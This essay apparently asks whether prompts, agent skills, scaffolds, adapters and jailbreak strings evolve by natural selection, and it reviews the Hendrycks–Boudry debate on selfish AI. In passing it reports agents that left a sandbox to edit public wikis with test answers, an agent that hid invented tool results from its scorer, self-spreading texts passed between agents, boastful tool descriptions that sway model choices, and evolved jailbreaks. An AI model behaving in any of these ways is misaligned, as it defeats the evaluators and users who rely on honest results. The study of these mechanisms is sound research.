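The fresh texts serve the same purpose as the neutral condition in the market experiment. Most of the themes were about as common before selection as after it, so they came mainly from the way Kimi writes texts meant to be contagious. Selection may have made the last theme less common, though that difference could have other causes. Other models, except Llama 3.3, had similar tendencies. Removing the themes made the texts spread somewhat less well on average, but some new texts that evolved without the themes spread successfully.

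The same process probably accounts for part of what Lopez saw. Models that associate persistence with spirals and resonance will produce those themes for thousands of unconnected users. Copying may also have contributed, because people posted seeds and others used them. Some users also publish persona manifestos so that developers will train future models on them. If that worked, it would be harder to distinguish copying from independent production, because later models would write about spirals unprompted but their text would still descend from earlier text through the training data.

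### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, allows only AI agents to post, so it should be an ideal place for text to spread between them. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports 10,323 "cascades" there in the first three weeks, but it counts any phrase of two to five words that at least two agents used. Agents that run on similar models will share many two-word phrases without having read each other's posts.

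Their results also conflict, so they are weak evidence of copying. In one analysis, an agent's chance of adopting a phrase rose with the number of times it had seen it, at a diminishing rate. In another, each extra exposure was associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption.

Exact repetition is better evidence of copying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found many word-for-word duplicates among Moltbook messages but few near-duplicates, which suggests that agents or their owners reused templates without adapting them. Such messages reproduce without varying, like copies of a weight file. However, one account, or one person with several accounts, may have posted many of the duplicates.

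After excluding a spam campaign, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts for ones that asked readers to pass something on. Using keywords and then a language model, they found about 2,000, written by roughly 400 authors. They then looked for later posts with the same links, the same sequences of ten words or a similar meaning.

One or a few accounts wrote nearly everything in each of the clusters that at first looked like successful contagion. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posted on matching schedules and most likely belonged to one person. Some other agents followed the request to repost, but no further agents seem to have picked it up from them, and the other agents stopped when the seven accounts did.

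The one doubtful exception was a mock religion called Crustafarianism, in which some activity continued after the main account slowed down. People had also noticed it and may have spread it themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced the site's talk of emerging AI consciousness to agents that showed clear signs of human involvement. Agents on the site adjusted little to feedback and had no shared memory of influential posts, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026).

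### Why the text stopped after one step

A text spreads only if each copy produces, on average, more than one further copy. If an agent that has adopted a text passes it on in a fraction *p* of its encounters, it must meet more than 1/*p* other agents for the text to spread, or more than five if *p* is 0.2. On Moltbook, there were almost no second-generation copies.

Papadopoulos and colleagues obtained longer chains in the laboratory. They connected agents in pairs, then erased each agent's conversation and had the agent continue with only the files it had saved. Some evolved texts passed through ten agents. In several of these chains, the message faded while the text kept spreading just as well. One text about the rights of AI systems ended up as a general invitation to treat other agents as real. Each agent had put the message into its own words and mixed it with its existing instructions.

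In Price's terms, this is a strong effect of rewriting. The instruction to pass the text on survived because texts without it left no offspring, but selection preserved the rest only when the researchers also scored agents on the original message. The search then found texts that told agents to copy them word for word. Hintze's programs and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also evolved more accurate copying, so this may be common when copying errors are harmful.

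A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions stopped almost all transmission along these chains. The researchers tested more than 150 texts over 15 generations, trying to evolve one that could overcome the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, but none got past the first agent. They also failed to evolve texts that spread through a local imitation of Moltbook, where a message had to compete with unrelated posts. The partial success there relied on an installation program that overwrote the next agent's instructions directly, without a model rewording them.

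### A wiki with a complete record

The best evidence of copying between agents outside a laboratory comes from a few small German wikis. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing found they could edit the wikis from inside their sandboxes, and left notes to help one another with the test questions. Each agent worked for about an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses the edits made under 1,201 usernames. The record preserves what was on a page before each edit, so the paper could compare what an agent wrote with what it could have read.

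They chose 17 cases in which two forms compete for the same job, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. If *ρ* is the share of form A already on the page, they model the probability that a newcomer writes A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent would write A regardless of what the page contained, and μ_B is the same for B. Otherwise the agent copies a form from the page, choosing each in proportion to its share of the uses there. Suppose μ_A is 0.05, μ_B is 0.04 and three of the ten uses on a page are A. A new agent then writes A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.3, or about 32 per cent.

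The sum of μ_A and μ_B estimates the share of choices made independently. It averaged 0.09 for names invented on the wiki, which leaves 91 per cent of choices to copying. It averaged 0.23 for near-synonyms such as "relay" and "bridge", and 0.28 for typing habits such as capital letters and commas in numbers. This order makes sense, because a model has its own punctuation habits but no habit of using a name it has never seen.

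The estimate may still be too high. The record shows what was on a page but not whether an agent read it. Agents on the same page usually had the same task, so some would have written alike anyway. But a shared task doesn't easily explain why agents matched the page in 72 per cent of the 348 cases where recent edits elsewhere favoured the other form.

Usernames followed a similar pattern. The agents built them from pieces such as "Agent", "Research" and "Scout", and only 6 per cent of the pieces had not appeared in an earlier name. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the popularity of these pieces with a model in which each newcomer picks its pieces at random from the last 30 names and invents a new one 7 per cent of the time.

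In that model, no piece is better than another, and popularity depends on what happened to be visible. This is drift, as in the neutral market. The researchers describe the winning pieces as having no advantage except that somebody used them first, but one of these was "OECD", which probably became common because agents were looking up that organisation's statistics. The wiki's text therefore had variation and heredity, and some forms were copied far more often than others, but mostly not because of their own qualities.

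## What selection acts on in each case

Words on the German wiki spread mostly by drift, and the other artifacts fall short of a paradigm population in different ways. The table describes the best-documented setting for each artifact, with whole models in the first row. "Measured" means that somebody counted or tested the property in at least one setting, "inferred" means that it follows from related evidence, and "unknown" means that there is no good evidence either way.

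| | Fidelity | Variation | Turnover | Competition | Dependence on intrinsic traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, from one version to the next | Intermediate (inferred) | Low, with few developers (inferred) | A release about every eight weeks at OpenAI (measured) | High (inferred) | Intermediate (inferred) |
| System prompts in the simulated markets | Intermediate (inferred) | High at first, then falling (measured) | Up to a tenth of the population per round (measured) | Low, only for places among the parents (inferred) | High (measured) |
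| Agent scaffolds in rewriting experiments | Nearly zero to nearly perfect, depending on the copier (measured) | Intermediate (inferred) | 80 new agents in two weeks (measured) | Intermediate, set by the program (inferred) | Low with three test games, higher with ten (measured) |
| LoRA adapters on Hugging Face | Exact for downloads (inferred), unknown after further training | High (inferred) | Low, with few recorded offspring (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
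| Skills on public registries | Exact for installs (inferred), unknown for adapted versions | High, with 0.5% of files identical (measured) | Low, with 97.5% of listings still there after 22 days (measured) | Low in the registry, higher within one agent's prompt (inferred) | Unknown |
| Jailbreak strings in public use | Exact when pasted (inferred), unknown when reworded | High (inferred) | Fast after each fix (inferred) | Unknown | High (inferred) |

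The rows for prompts and scaffolds come from experiments in which researchers set the population size or the pace of replacement. These experiments show how the artifacts can evolve, but public copying may work quite differently. Nobody knows how much the contents of adapters and skills affect whether people copy them, which is a serious gap because the last column distinguishes selection from luck.

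Biologists have made similar tables. The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates genes very high on fidelity and high on variation and turnover, and rates species very low on turnover. It rates individual organisms low on fidelity, presumably because sex breaks up each parent's combination of genes. Yet organisms are the usual example of natural selection, so a low score in one column doesn't rule out natural selection among artifacts.

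### Are the small files more Darwinian?

The small files and weight files both copy exactly, but changed versions of the small files are easier to make. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a scaffold would have about 320 descendants in the eight weeks between two OpenAI releases. Many of those would be siblings, so there would be far fewer generations.

Li and colleagues found that artifacts that are easy to rewrite can lose fidelity. A small artifact therefore has the advantage only if the editing method changes a little at a time or the archive keeps the old versions.

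People could revise adapters and skills far more often than companies train models, but they rarely build on each other's versions. Arthur distinguishes cumulative selection from a progressive sieve, in which beads fall through a stack of increasingly fine meshes. The stack sorts a fixed set of beads, so the finest mesh alone would give the same result. A skill registry where users choose among ready-made files works mostly like the sieve, unless authors build new skills from the popular ones.

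The claim therefore holds for prompts and scaffolds under experimental conditions. It is plausible for jailbreak strings and doubtful for most public adapters and skills. Whole models even fit the competition condition better, since a customer gained by one company is often lost by another.

### The file, the agent and its behaviour

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), arguments about "the" unit of selection often confuse four questions: what interacts with the environment, what gets copied, who benefits, and what has the adaptations. Dawkins originally gave the replicator two roles, producing copies and influencing its own survival. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull separated these roles. He kept *replicator* for "an entity that passes on its structure directly in replication". An *interactor* meets its environment as a whole, in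 a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. A fast deer is an interactor, and the genes that make it fast are replicators.

For an AI agent, the prompt, skill or adapter is the replicator. The interactor is usually the running agent, which consists of the base model, its scaffold and the files it has loaded. The agent's behaviour is a trait of the interactor, as speed is a trait of a deer. Selection can favour a behaviour, but only the files (and occasionally the weights) pass it on.

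Several experiments support treating the combination of model and scaffold as the interactor. *Failure as a Process* (2026) tested three coding scaffolds with seven models each, and the pass rates of the 21 pairs ranged from 19 to 45 per cent. Changing either the model or the scaffold substantially changed the pass rate. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code made 92.4 per cent of its recognised file edits with the scaffold's built-in tools, whereas models in scaffolds that offer little more than a command line relied heavily on shell commands and short Python scripts.

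The evidence for skills is more direct. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, gave agents the same skills on 87 tasks, using every combination of three models and three scaffolds. On 37 per cent of the tasks, the skills raised the pass rate for some combinations and lowered it for others. The records of the agents' work suggest that skills lowered the pass rate partly because some agents struggled to carry out or adapt the recommended procedure.

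The combination of skill and model doesn't reproduce as a unit, however. When a satisfied user recommends a skill, the next person copies the skill's folder and may run it on a different model. Suppose a skill raises the success rate by ten points on one model and lowers it by ten on another, and a user of the first model passes it to a user of the second. If Price's equation uses success as the score, the drop counts as slippage between parent and child, although the files are identical. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill text can also have different powers on different computers, because the host program decides which tools the agent may use.

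Dawkins also distinguished *germ-line* replicators, which can have an endless line of descendants, from *dead-end* ones. The DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line, and the DNA in her wing is dead-end. A skill's published copy is like the DNA in the egg. Most installed copies are like the DNA in the wing, because few users publish anything based on them. Installs can still affect evolution indirectly, for example by encouraging the author to develop the skill further or by raising its ranking.

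A piece of text can also influence its own copying without affecting how well the agent works. Li and colleagues added a comment above their numbered search table with an instruction for the rewriting model to keep it. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 changed or lost the table in 11.4 per cent of rewrites, compared with about half without a comment. In full evolutionary runs, 20 of 68 accepted edits lost the table when it had no comment, and none of 46 did when it had the instruction. Here the text is its own interactor, since the rewriting model responds to it directly. Such an instruction could also protect harmful code. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roesner and Kohno in which a malicious component persisted for 8 to 21 generations in two self-improving coding systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine.

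### A skill with a good description and poor code

Suppose two skills turn tables in PDF files into spreadsheets. Skill A has an attractive description, but its code works only 30 per cent of the time. Skill B has a dull description and works 90 per cent of the time. Of a thousand people who see both, 800 install A and 200 install B. Each person tries the skill once and deletes it if it fails. That leaves 240 users of A and 180 of B, so the less reliable skill has more users.

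Suppose everyone whose skill failed tries the other one. The 560 disappointed users of A install B, and 504 of them keep it. The 20 disappointed users of B install A, and 6 keep it.

| | Total installs | Remaining users |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 820 | 246 |
| Skill B | 760 | 684 |

B now has nearly three times as many users, but A still has more installs. A registry that ranks skills by installs, as skills.sh does, would show A first to the next thousand people.

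The replicator is always the whole folder, description and code together, but the interactor changes. Before installation, the interactor is the listing, because a person or an agent sees the name and description first. After installation, it is the agent that runs the code. A's poor code spreads by hitchhiking on its description, much as a neutral table can survive in a useful file.

The remaining two questions from the philosophy of biology, who benefits from selection and what shows adaptation, also have different answers here. A's lineage benefits, and its author may too, but its users don't. A's description is well suited to attracting installs, though that may be due to a skilled author rather than past selection. Nothing about A is an adaptation for reading PDFs.

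Nobody seems to have tested this directly with people who install skills, but *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with language models that choose tools. Each model received a request and two tools that differed only in their descriptions. One description had an added sentence claiming that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3 per cent of tests and the original in 10.5 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, also used the edited tool nearly eight times as often as the original. Overall success hardly changed, since the tools did the same thing.

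The order of the tools also affected which one the models used. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2 per cent of tests and the second in 13.6 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second. A tool can therefore be used more often than another without any intrinsic difference between them. Faghih and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out this effect.

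Across ten models, the tool with the boastful description beat the original by 81.8 to 7.3 per cent, but it roughly tied with a tool whose description combined several such edits. If every author boasted, descriptions would get longer and more insistent without helping anyone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to sway. A model choosing a tool for one request also differs from a person deciding what to install.

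In practice, descriptions may mislead less than in the example. For 23 tasks that need one skill, Cheng and colleagues compared the benchmark's own skill with the five marketplace skills that seemed most relevant. In 23 per cent of cases, a lower-ranked candidate outperformed the first choice. Ranking candidates by whether they supported the operations the task required raised the first choice's pass rate by 4.4 to 5.8 percentage points. Choosing by apparent relevance therefore lowered pass rates moderately. The marketplace candidates all had at least 100 downloads, which may have excluded some of the worst.

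*SkillCT* (2026) points out that a skill may complete its task even though its description doesn't match what it does, so a good result doesn't prove that the description is honest. For example, a PDF skill that also sent the user's files elsewhere would pass a test that checked only the spreadsheets it produced.

### Products and companies as a higher level

Skills sit inside agents, and agents sit inside products that companies sell. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished two kinds of selection that can occur when parts belong to larger wholes, according to *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first kind counts parts, so a whole's fitness is the average fitness of its parts, and the question is whether belonging to a certain whole affects how well a part does. In the second kind, a whole has its own fitness, which depends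 on how many new wholes it produces.

Suppose product X installs skill A for all its customers and product Y installs skill B. Each starts with 100 customers, and a year later X has 60 and Y has 180. If we count parts, each customer has one copy of the skill, so competition between the products has favoured B, the better skill, even though A gets more installs in an open registry. If we count wholes, customer numbers don't matter directly. Suppose two start-ups copy Y's design and nobody copies X's. Y then has two offspring and X has none.

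Real products seldom have offspring in this sense, although claw-code arguably descends from Claude Code. Features move between products more easily. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Codex, OpenAI's agent, had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its vocabulary for hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands. The replicator in this case is an individual feature, which is smaller than the product or even the scaffold.

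Companies mostly grow, shrink or close, and few produce new companies that resemble them. According to *What are the ‘levels’ in levels of selection?*, multilevel selection requires only that parts belong to wholes and that both separately undergo natural selection. If natural selection requires reproduction, companies barely meet the second condition. They are still part of the artifacts' environment and affect which ones survive and spread. When a company fails, its good prompts disappear along with its bad ones, and a dominant company can spread a mediocre prompt to millions of users.

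This makes it risky to infer an artifact's quality from a product's success. For example, Y may have gained customers because it uses a better base model. Its growth would then correlate with skill B even if B had made no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that an interactor at some level need not have adaptations at that level. It also reports Okasha's conclusion that Price's equation doesn't separate causes correctly in every kind of multilevel selection.

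### The traits that spread

Selection in these settings rewards several traits, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

| Trait | Where selection has favoured it | Where this is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | Scaffolds and prompts in experiments with large enough tests | Instruction files and skills in everyday use |
| Low cost | Prompts in the token market, Hintze's programs | Prompts in real businesses |
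| Portability across models | Nowhere | Public prompts, scaffolds and skills |
| Appeal to the chooser | Tool descriptions, with a model as the chooser | Skills that people install |
| Survival of filters | An agent that hid invented tool results from the scoring program | Public jailbreak strings and malicious skills |
| Surviving rewriting | Hintze's programs, contagious texts in chains of agents | Public prompts and skills |

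Some prompts and scaffolds have worked well after researchers moved them to another model, but nobody had selected them for portability. Copying by users would favour portability only if people with different models shared the same files. If everyone in a community uses Claude, a skill that fails on other models is at no disadvantage. The closest example is the switch from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, but that changed only a file name, and the contents may not have become more portable.

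The evidence for selection by filters is also stronger in the laboratory than in public. Pilgrim and colleagues mention AutoDAN, a program that evolves jailbreak strings with a genetic algorithm, so selection for getting past safety training is possible. The same process probably happens in public, but this is mostly a common-sense inference. It is not known whether the malicious skills that scanners miss spread further than the ones they catch.

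### When artifacts change the models

Selection among artifacts would matter more if it also changed the models underneath, which seems most likely for scaffolds. Developers train coding agents partly on trajectories, step-by-step records of an agent at work, and every trajectory comes from some scaffold. According to *DCAS* (2026), almost every public open model that does well at command-line work was trained mainly on trajectories from one scaffold, OpenHands.

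Scaffolds differ in the working habits they impose. Claude Code and OpenCode call for an agent to plan before it changes any code, while mini-swe-agent has no planning stage. A model that trains on one scaffold's records could learn its habits along with the programming. If the model then worked best in that scaffold, more people would use it and produce more records. Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown the whole loop. Researchers may also have chosen OpenHands because it was open and convenient.

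A model's habits can change between versions. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* found that Claude Opus 4.6 used a command for reading selected lines of a file in 6.9 per cent of cases, and Opus 5 in 57.7 per cent. Use of a setting that shortens test reports rose from 22.7 to 99.8 per cent. Training inside a scaffold that favours short outputs could cause such changes, but so could many other kinds of training.

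Published text could also affect later models if it entered their training data. More than a million skills are public, and some users post persona manifestos to influence later models. Selection among these texts would influence a model only if the widely copied ones had more effect than the rest. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training, which would cancel much of the advantage of having many identical copies. Reworded descendants of a text would be more likely to remain in the training data.

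Training models on published skills would most likely affect the rewriting term of Price's equation. If a model were trained on thousands of skills that advertise their own effectiveness, it might add similar claims to new skills unprompted. A trait that spread by selection in one generation of artifacts would then appear in the next as mutation bias. There seems to be no direct evidence that published prompts or skills have had this effect.

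Companies can also deliberately build a successful prompting trick into a model. Prompts that asked a model to reason step by step became popular in 2022, and developers later trained models to reason before answering even without such a prompt. This loosely resembles what biologists call *genetic assimilation*, in which a trait that first needed an environmental trigger comes to develop without it. Here, people noticed that the prompts worked and designed the training accordingly. The prompts' success may have influenced the models, but this did not require any prompt to leave descendants.

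## Natural selection or breeding: the dispute

People are selecting when they decide what to train into a model or which skill to install. Philosophers and biologists who argue about evolving AI disagree over whether such choices amount to breeding, and whether breeding would make the result safe. They mostly have whole models in mind, but parts of the dispute apply better to small files such as skills.

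### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks started the current debate in 2023 with a paper titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reduces the argument to three claims:

1. Natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development.
3. Future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will weaken human control and could be catastrophic.

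"Selfish" here doesn't imply feelings or a plan. It covers traits such as self-preservation, deception and power-seeking, which help a system's information to spread.

Hendrycks supports the second claim with Lewontin's conditions. He argues that there are many AI systems, that they will differ in fitness, and that developers will keep and copy some features more than others. He supports the first claim with an argument from biology, where altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for example when it helps relatives or when the favour is likely to be returned. He doesn't expect those circumstances to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

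Hendrycks's argument differs from the better-known one about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on and gather resources, whether or not it evolved. His argument depends on selection to produce such behaviour. This is its weakest point, because Lewontin's conditions specify when selection occurs but not which traits it favours. In the simulated markets, the same starting prompts evolved towards careful working under one payment rule and towards silence under the other.

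### Boudry and Friederich's reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a minimum. They use Godfrey-Smith's graded framework to ask how strongly Darwinian the process is. The dimensions they name are fidelity, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, how much success depends on intrinsic traits, and reproductive specialisation (the division between cells that can found a new generation and cells that can't). Their marginal cases include slime moulds, empires that grow without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without variation.

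They find it hard to place AI on the scale of copying fidelity. Copying DNA introduces an error in about one letter in 100,000, and proofreading and repair then reduce the rate at least a hundredfold. Nobody knows what the equivalent source of mutations is for AI systems, and they complain that Hendrycks doesn't specify one. The source is clearer for the small files, because downloads are exact and nearly all variation comes from people or models editing the text or training the weights further.

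Boudry and Friederich also raise considerations beyond the five scales described earlier. One is *horizontal transmission*, in which traits pass between unrelated lineages instead of from parent to child. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, and natural selection then explains less of the outcome. Another is the size of the changes, since developers can replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps.

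Boudry and Friederich think the most important consideration is that intelligent agents direct AI development. Engineers understand AI systems imperfectly, but well enough to predict what some changes will do, so they can make leaps that random mutation could not. When a designer has already discarded the bad options, selection explains less of the result. Boudry and Friederich therefore place AI development far from the paradigm cases of natural selection. They say this would still hold if self-improving AI systems replaced the human designers.

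However, tangled descent offers little reassurance. Bacteria often exchange genes across lineages, and they acquire antibiotic resistance partly in this way. The biologist Rob Brooks uses the comparison with bacteria as a warning in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*. A language model might predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code for them and add it, without waiting for a useful mutation. A population of such models would be less Darwinian in this respect and would adapt faster.

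Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AI development to domestication. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing animals with traits that people wanted, such as docility, and Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers, customers and regulators are doing something similar. In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry points out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by itself after defeating its rivals in the wild. If a chatbot encourages suicide, its maker hurries to change it. Boudry and Friederich think competition between companies doesn't alter this, because even a ruthless market is different from blind selection. They compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies that developed under commercial pressure.

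The argument about directed change concerns how variation arises, while the argument about domestication concerns selection. For most of history, dog breeders had no influence over which mutations arose and controlled only which dogs had puppies. Conversely, someone can write a skill with great foresight and then publish it in a registry where nobody controls what spreads. Domestication therefore depends much more on who controls selection than on where the variation comes from.

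Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on human supervision. If superintelligent systems "went feral", reproducing without that supervision, selection could favour those that resisted being switched off. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous.

### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objections

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Because it includes components, the definition covers prompts and adapters as well as models. In the subtitle, they warn of a new "major transition", the term Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used for events such as the origin of multicellular life.

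The article's breeder scenarios include methods that repeatedly vary and test system prompts, user prompts or whole models. Its ecosystem scenarios include the simulated computer Tierra, where parasites evolved, and then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had selected for either. The authors also think that when AI can evolve further complexity by itself may matter more than when it matches human intelligence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry agrees with them that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on human-level intelligence.

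The two sides disagree about whether the comparison with domestic animals is reassuring. Müller and his co-authors argue that breeders select animals for traits such as coat colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them. People will select AI for cognitive capacity, they argue, and people control animals because their own cognitive capacity is superior. Boudry replies that chess programs have become vastly stronger over several decades without becoming harder to control.

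The chess example is limited because a chess program can only choose moves, so more skill gives it no new influence over its owners. A more skilled coding agent is better at changing files, which may include the files that test it, as when an agent deleted the markers that revealed invented results. Capability and controllability may therefore be closely linked in agent scaffolds but almost unrelated in a prompt that writes limericks.

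Müller and his co-authors also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Where people share open weights and agent templates, copying and modification are easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what survives. "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology," they write. This is a fair description of how easily people can copy and edit the small files, but it is less accurate about what people do, since few public adapters or skills have recorded descendants by other authors.

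Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also endorse the article's proposal to treat adapters, fine-tuned models and merges as genetic material. The comparison makes sense in that these files carry traits from one model to another and people can combine them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution, cites the inheritance of acquired traits as a reason AI could evolve faster than organisms. But the comparison to genetic material works best for lines of repeatedly fine-tuned models, because adapters seldom have descendants.

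The institute also reports the article's strongest recommendation, that people keep complete and centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. That might be possible for frontier models, but it isn't for an 800-word text file that anyone can paste into a message.

### Are many users many breeders?

Boudry answers the objection about decentralised control by arguing that many selectors amount to many breeders. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the separate, often unconscious decisions of thousands of people. He adds that if people want different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on one dangerous type, just as dogs diverged into many breeds.

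Darwin called this process *unconscious selection*. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs because he wants good dogs, and over generations the breed changes without his intending it. Many users of prompts and skills similarly keep what works and recommend it to colleagues, without thinking about the future of the population.

But human choices can also shape something that nobody wants. Farmers who weed rice fields by hand pull up plants that don't look like rice. Over many generations, this helped turn one kind of barnyard grass into a close mimic of rice, but nobody would say that the farmers bred the weed. Thousands of choices therefore count as breeding only if the choosers want the trait that their choices spread.

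By that standard, public jailbreak strings are bred, because their users want text that gets past a model's safety training and share what succeeds. The model's developer is more like the rice farmer, since each fix stops some strings and leaves the others. Malicious skills resemble the weed even more closely, because a scanner that removes the obviously harmful ones leaves those that look innocent. A skill with a good description and poor code is an intermediate case, because its users want a skill that works but choose it by its description, which may be misleading.

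The diversity of users is also less protective than Boudry suggests, because different tastes cancel out only where users disagree. Suppose that half the visitors to a registry want skills that give long answers and half want short ones. Giving long answers gains a skill ten extra installs per hundred visitors in one group and loses it ten in the other, so long answers bring no overall advantage. But everyone chooses partly on the basis of descriptions, and a boast in the description gains ten installs per hundred visitors in both groups. Skills will continue to vary in the length of their answers, but more and more of them will have boastful descriptions.

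Müller and his co-authors also note that selection acts at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, but a platform may then favour whatever holds attention or avoids filters, and attackers will favour offensive ability. Boudry accepts this but still calls it breeding, by people with bad aims. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. He argues that cigarettes do harm because of what their makers wanted, and that calling cigarettes selfish explains nothing further.

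This works when somebody intended the harmful trait, but less well for the token market, where Pilgrim and colleagues set a price on words and got agents that were nearly always wrong. The researchers chose the pricing rule, but neither the rule nor the model that rewrote the prompts was meant to produce wrong answers. Selection can produce harm that no one chose even under full human control, as when breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

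### The letters in PNAS

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's criticism in July 2026 under the title *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal, and Boudry answered them on his own website.

The reply argues that as AI systems become more complex, evaluators will have to judge them by their behaviour, which it calls "phenotypic" testing, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of finding no such failure. A tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one, and would also have to know which conditions to test.

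Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders have always worked like this. For thousands of years they chose dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing any genetics. He concedes that AI engineering may be returning to an older style, in which makers don't fully understand how their products work.

The answer doesn't fully address rare failures. A dog with a dangerous temperament is one animal, but a faulty file may have a million exact copies that all fail in the same circumstances. If people use those copies ten million times and one use in 10,000 fails, there will be about a thousand failures.

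An evaluator can inspect what small text files pass on, which is an advantage here. Pilgrim and colleagues found the instructions to stay silent by reading their evolved prompts. A reader can learn far less from an adapter's numbers. Even for text, reading is not always enough, because a text's effect depends on the model.

The reply's main argument for acting now is the precautionary principle. Boudry objects that the principle counts the possible harms of a new technology but not the benefits lost by restricting it. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels, and the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although COVID-19 caused more clots than the vaccine did. He is more sympathetic to a narrower rule from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, which applies only to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

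Müller and colleagues quote the 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle, which covers only cost-effective measures. Their own version is more demanding. They write that when the possibilities include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. For small files, the Rio version is enough to justify some action. Restricting the exchange of prompts would be a heavy burden and would probably fail, but asking registries to record which skill another was adapted from would be little burden, even if Boudry is right about the danger.

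The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines without being instructed to. Müller and colleagues see this self-copying as a possible route into the ecosystem scenario, not as a product of evolution.

### When would a file spread against its users' interests?

Boudry's second essay makes an argument about deception that seems to apply differently to small files. In biology, he explains, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth doesn't know that its wing markings mislead birds, but moths with better markings leave more offspring. A deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He therefore regards the deception that researchers report in language models as imitation of human text.

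Boudry may underestimate the connection even for models, since a model that misleads its evaluators may be more likely to reach the market. For a skill, the connection is direct. If its description claims too much and people install it for that reason, the false claim causes the copying, even though the skill, like the moth, intends nothing.

That would be only the start of a case for evolved deception. Boudry's standard is that deceptive variants must outcompete honest ones over many generations, and that deceptiveness must be heritable and increase fitness in the real environment. The experiment with boastful tool descriptions showed an advantage in a single round of choices made by models. Nobody appears to have shown that any artifact in public use meets the rest of the standard.

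A registry could test it as follows:

1. Pick several skills that do the same job, and prepare versions of each with a modest and an exaggerated description.
2. Show them to users in random order and hide the install counts, so that neither position nor existing popularity affects the choice.
3. Record which versions users install, how well their tasks go, and which versions other authors adapt.
4. Check whether the adapted skills keep the exaggeration.
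5. Tell the users how each version performed, and ask whether they would choose it again.

The exaggerated skills would be spreading against their users' interests if they spread further, served users worse, passed the exaggeration on and lost their appeal once users knew the facts. The last condition matters because people may knowingly accept a worse result for a lower price, and a trait they accept with full information is not parasitic.

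The result would not show where the exaggeration came from. If authors add it deliberately, Boudry would call it ordinary false advertising that selection merely rewards. To support Hendrycks, a study would need to find exaggeration increasing in lineages whose authors never intended it, for example because a model rewrote each description and users favoured the more insistent versions.

Persona prompts that people post online are harder to judge because many of their users are glad to spread them. Asking those users whether they would make the same choice again won't help while they still hold the beliefs that the persona encouraged. Asking people who have stopped would be more informative, as would comparing users' health and relationships with those of similar people who never used such prompts.

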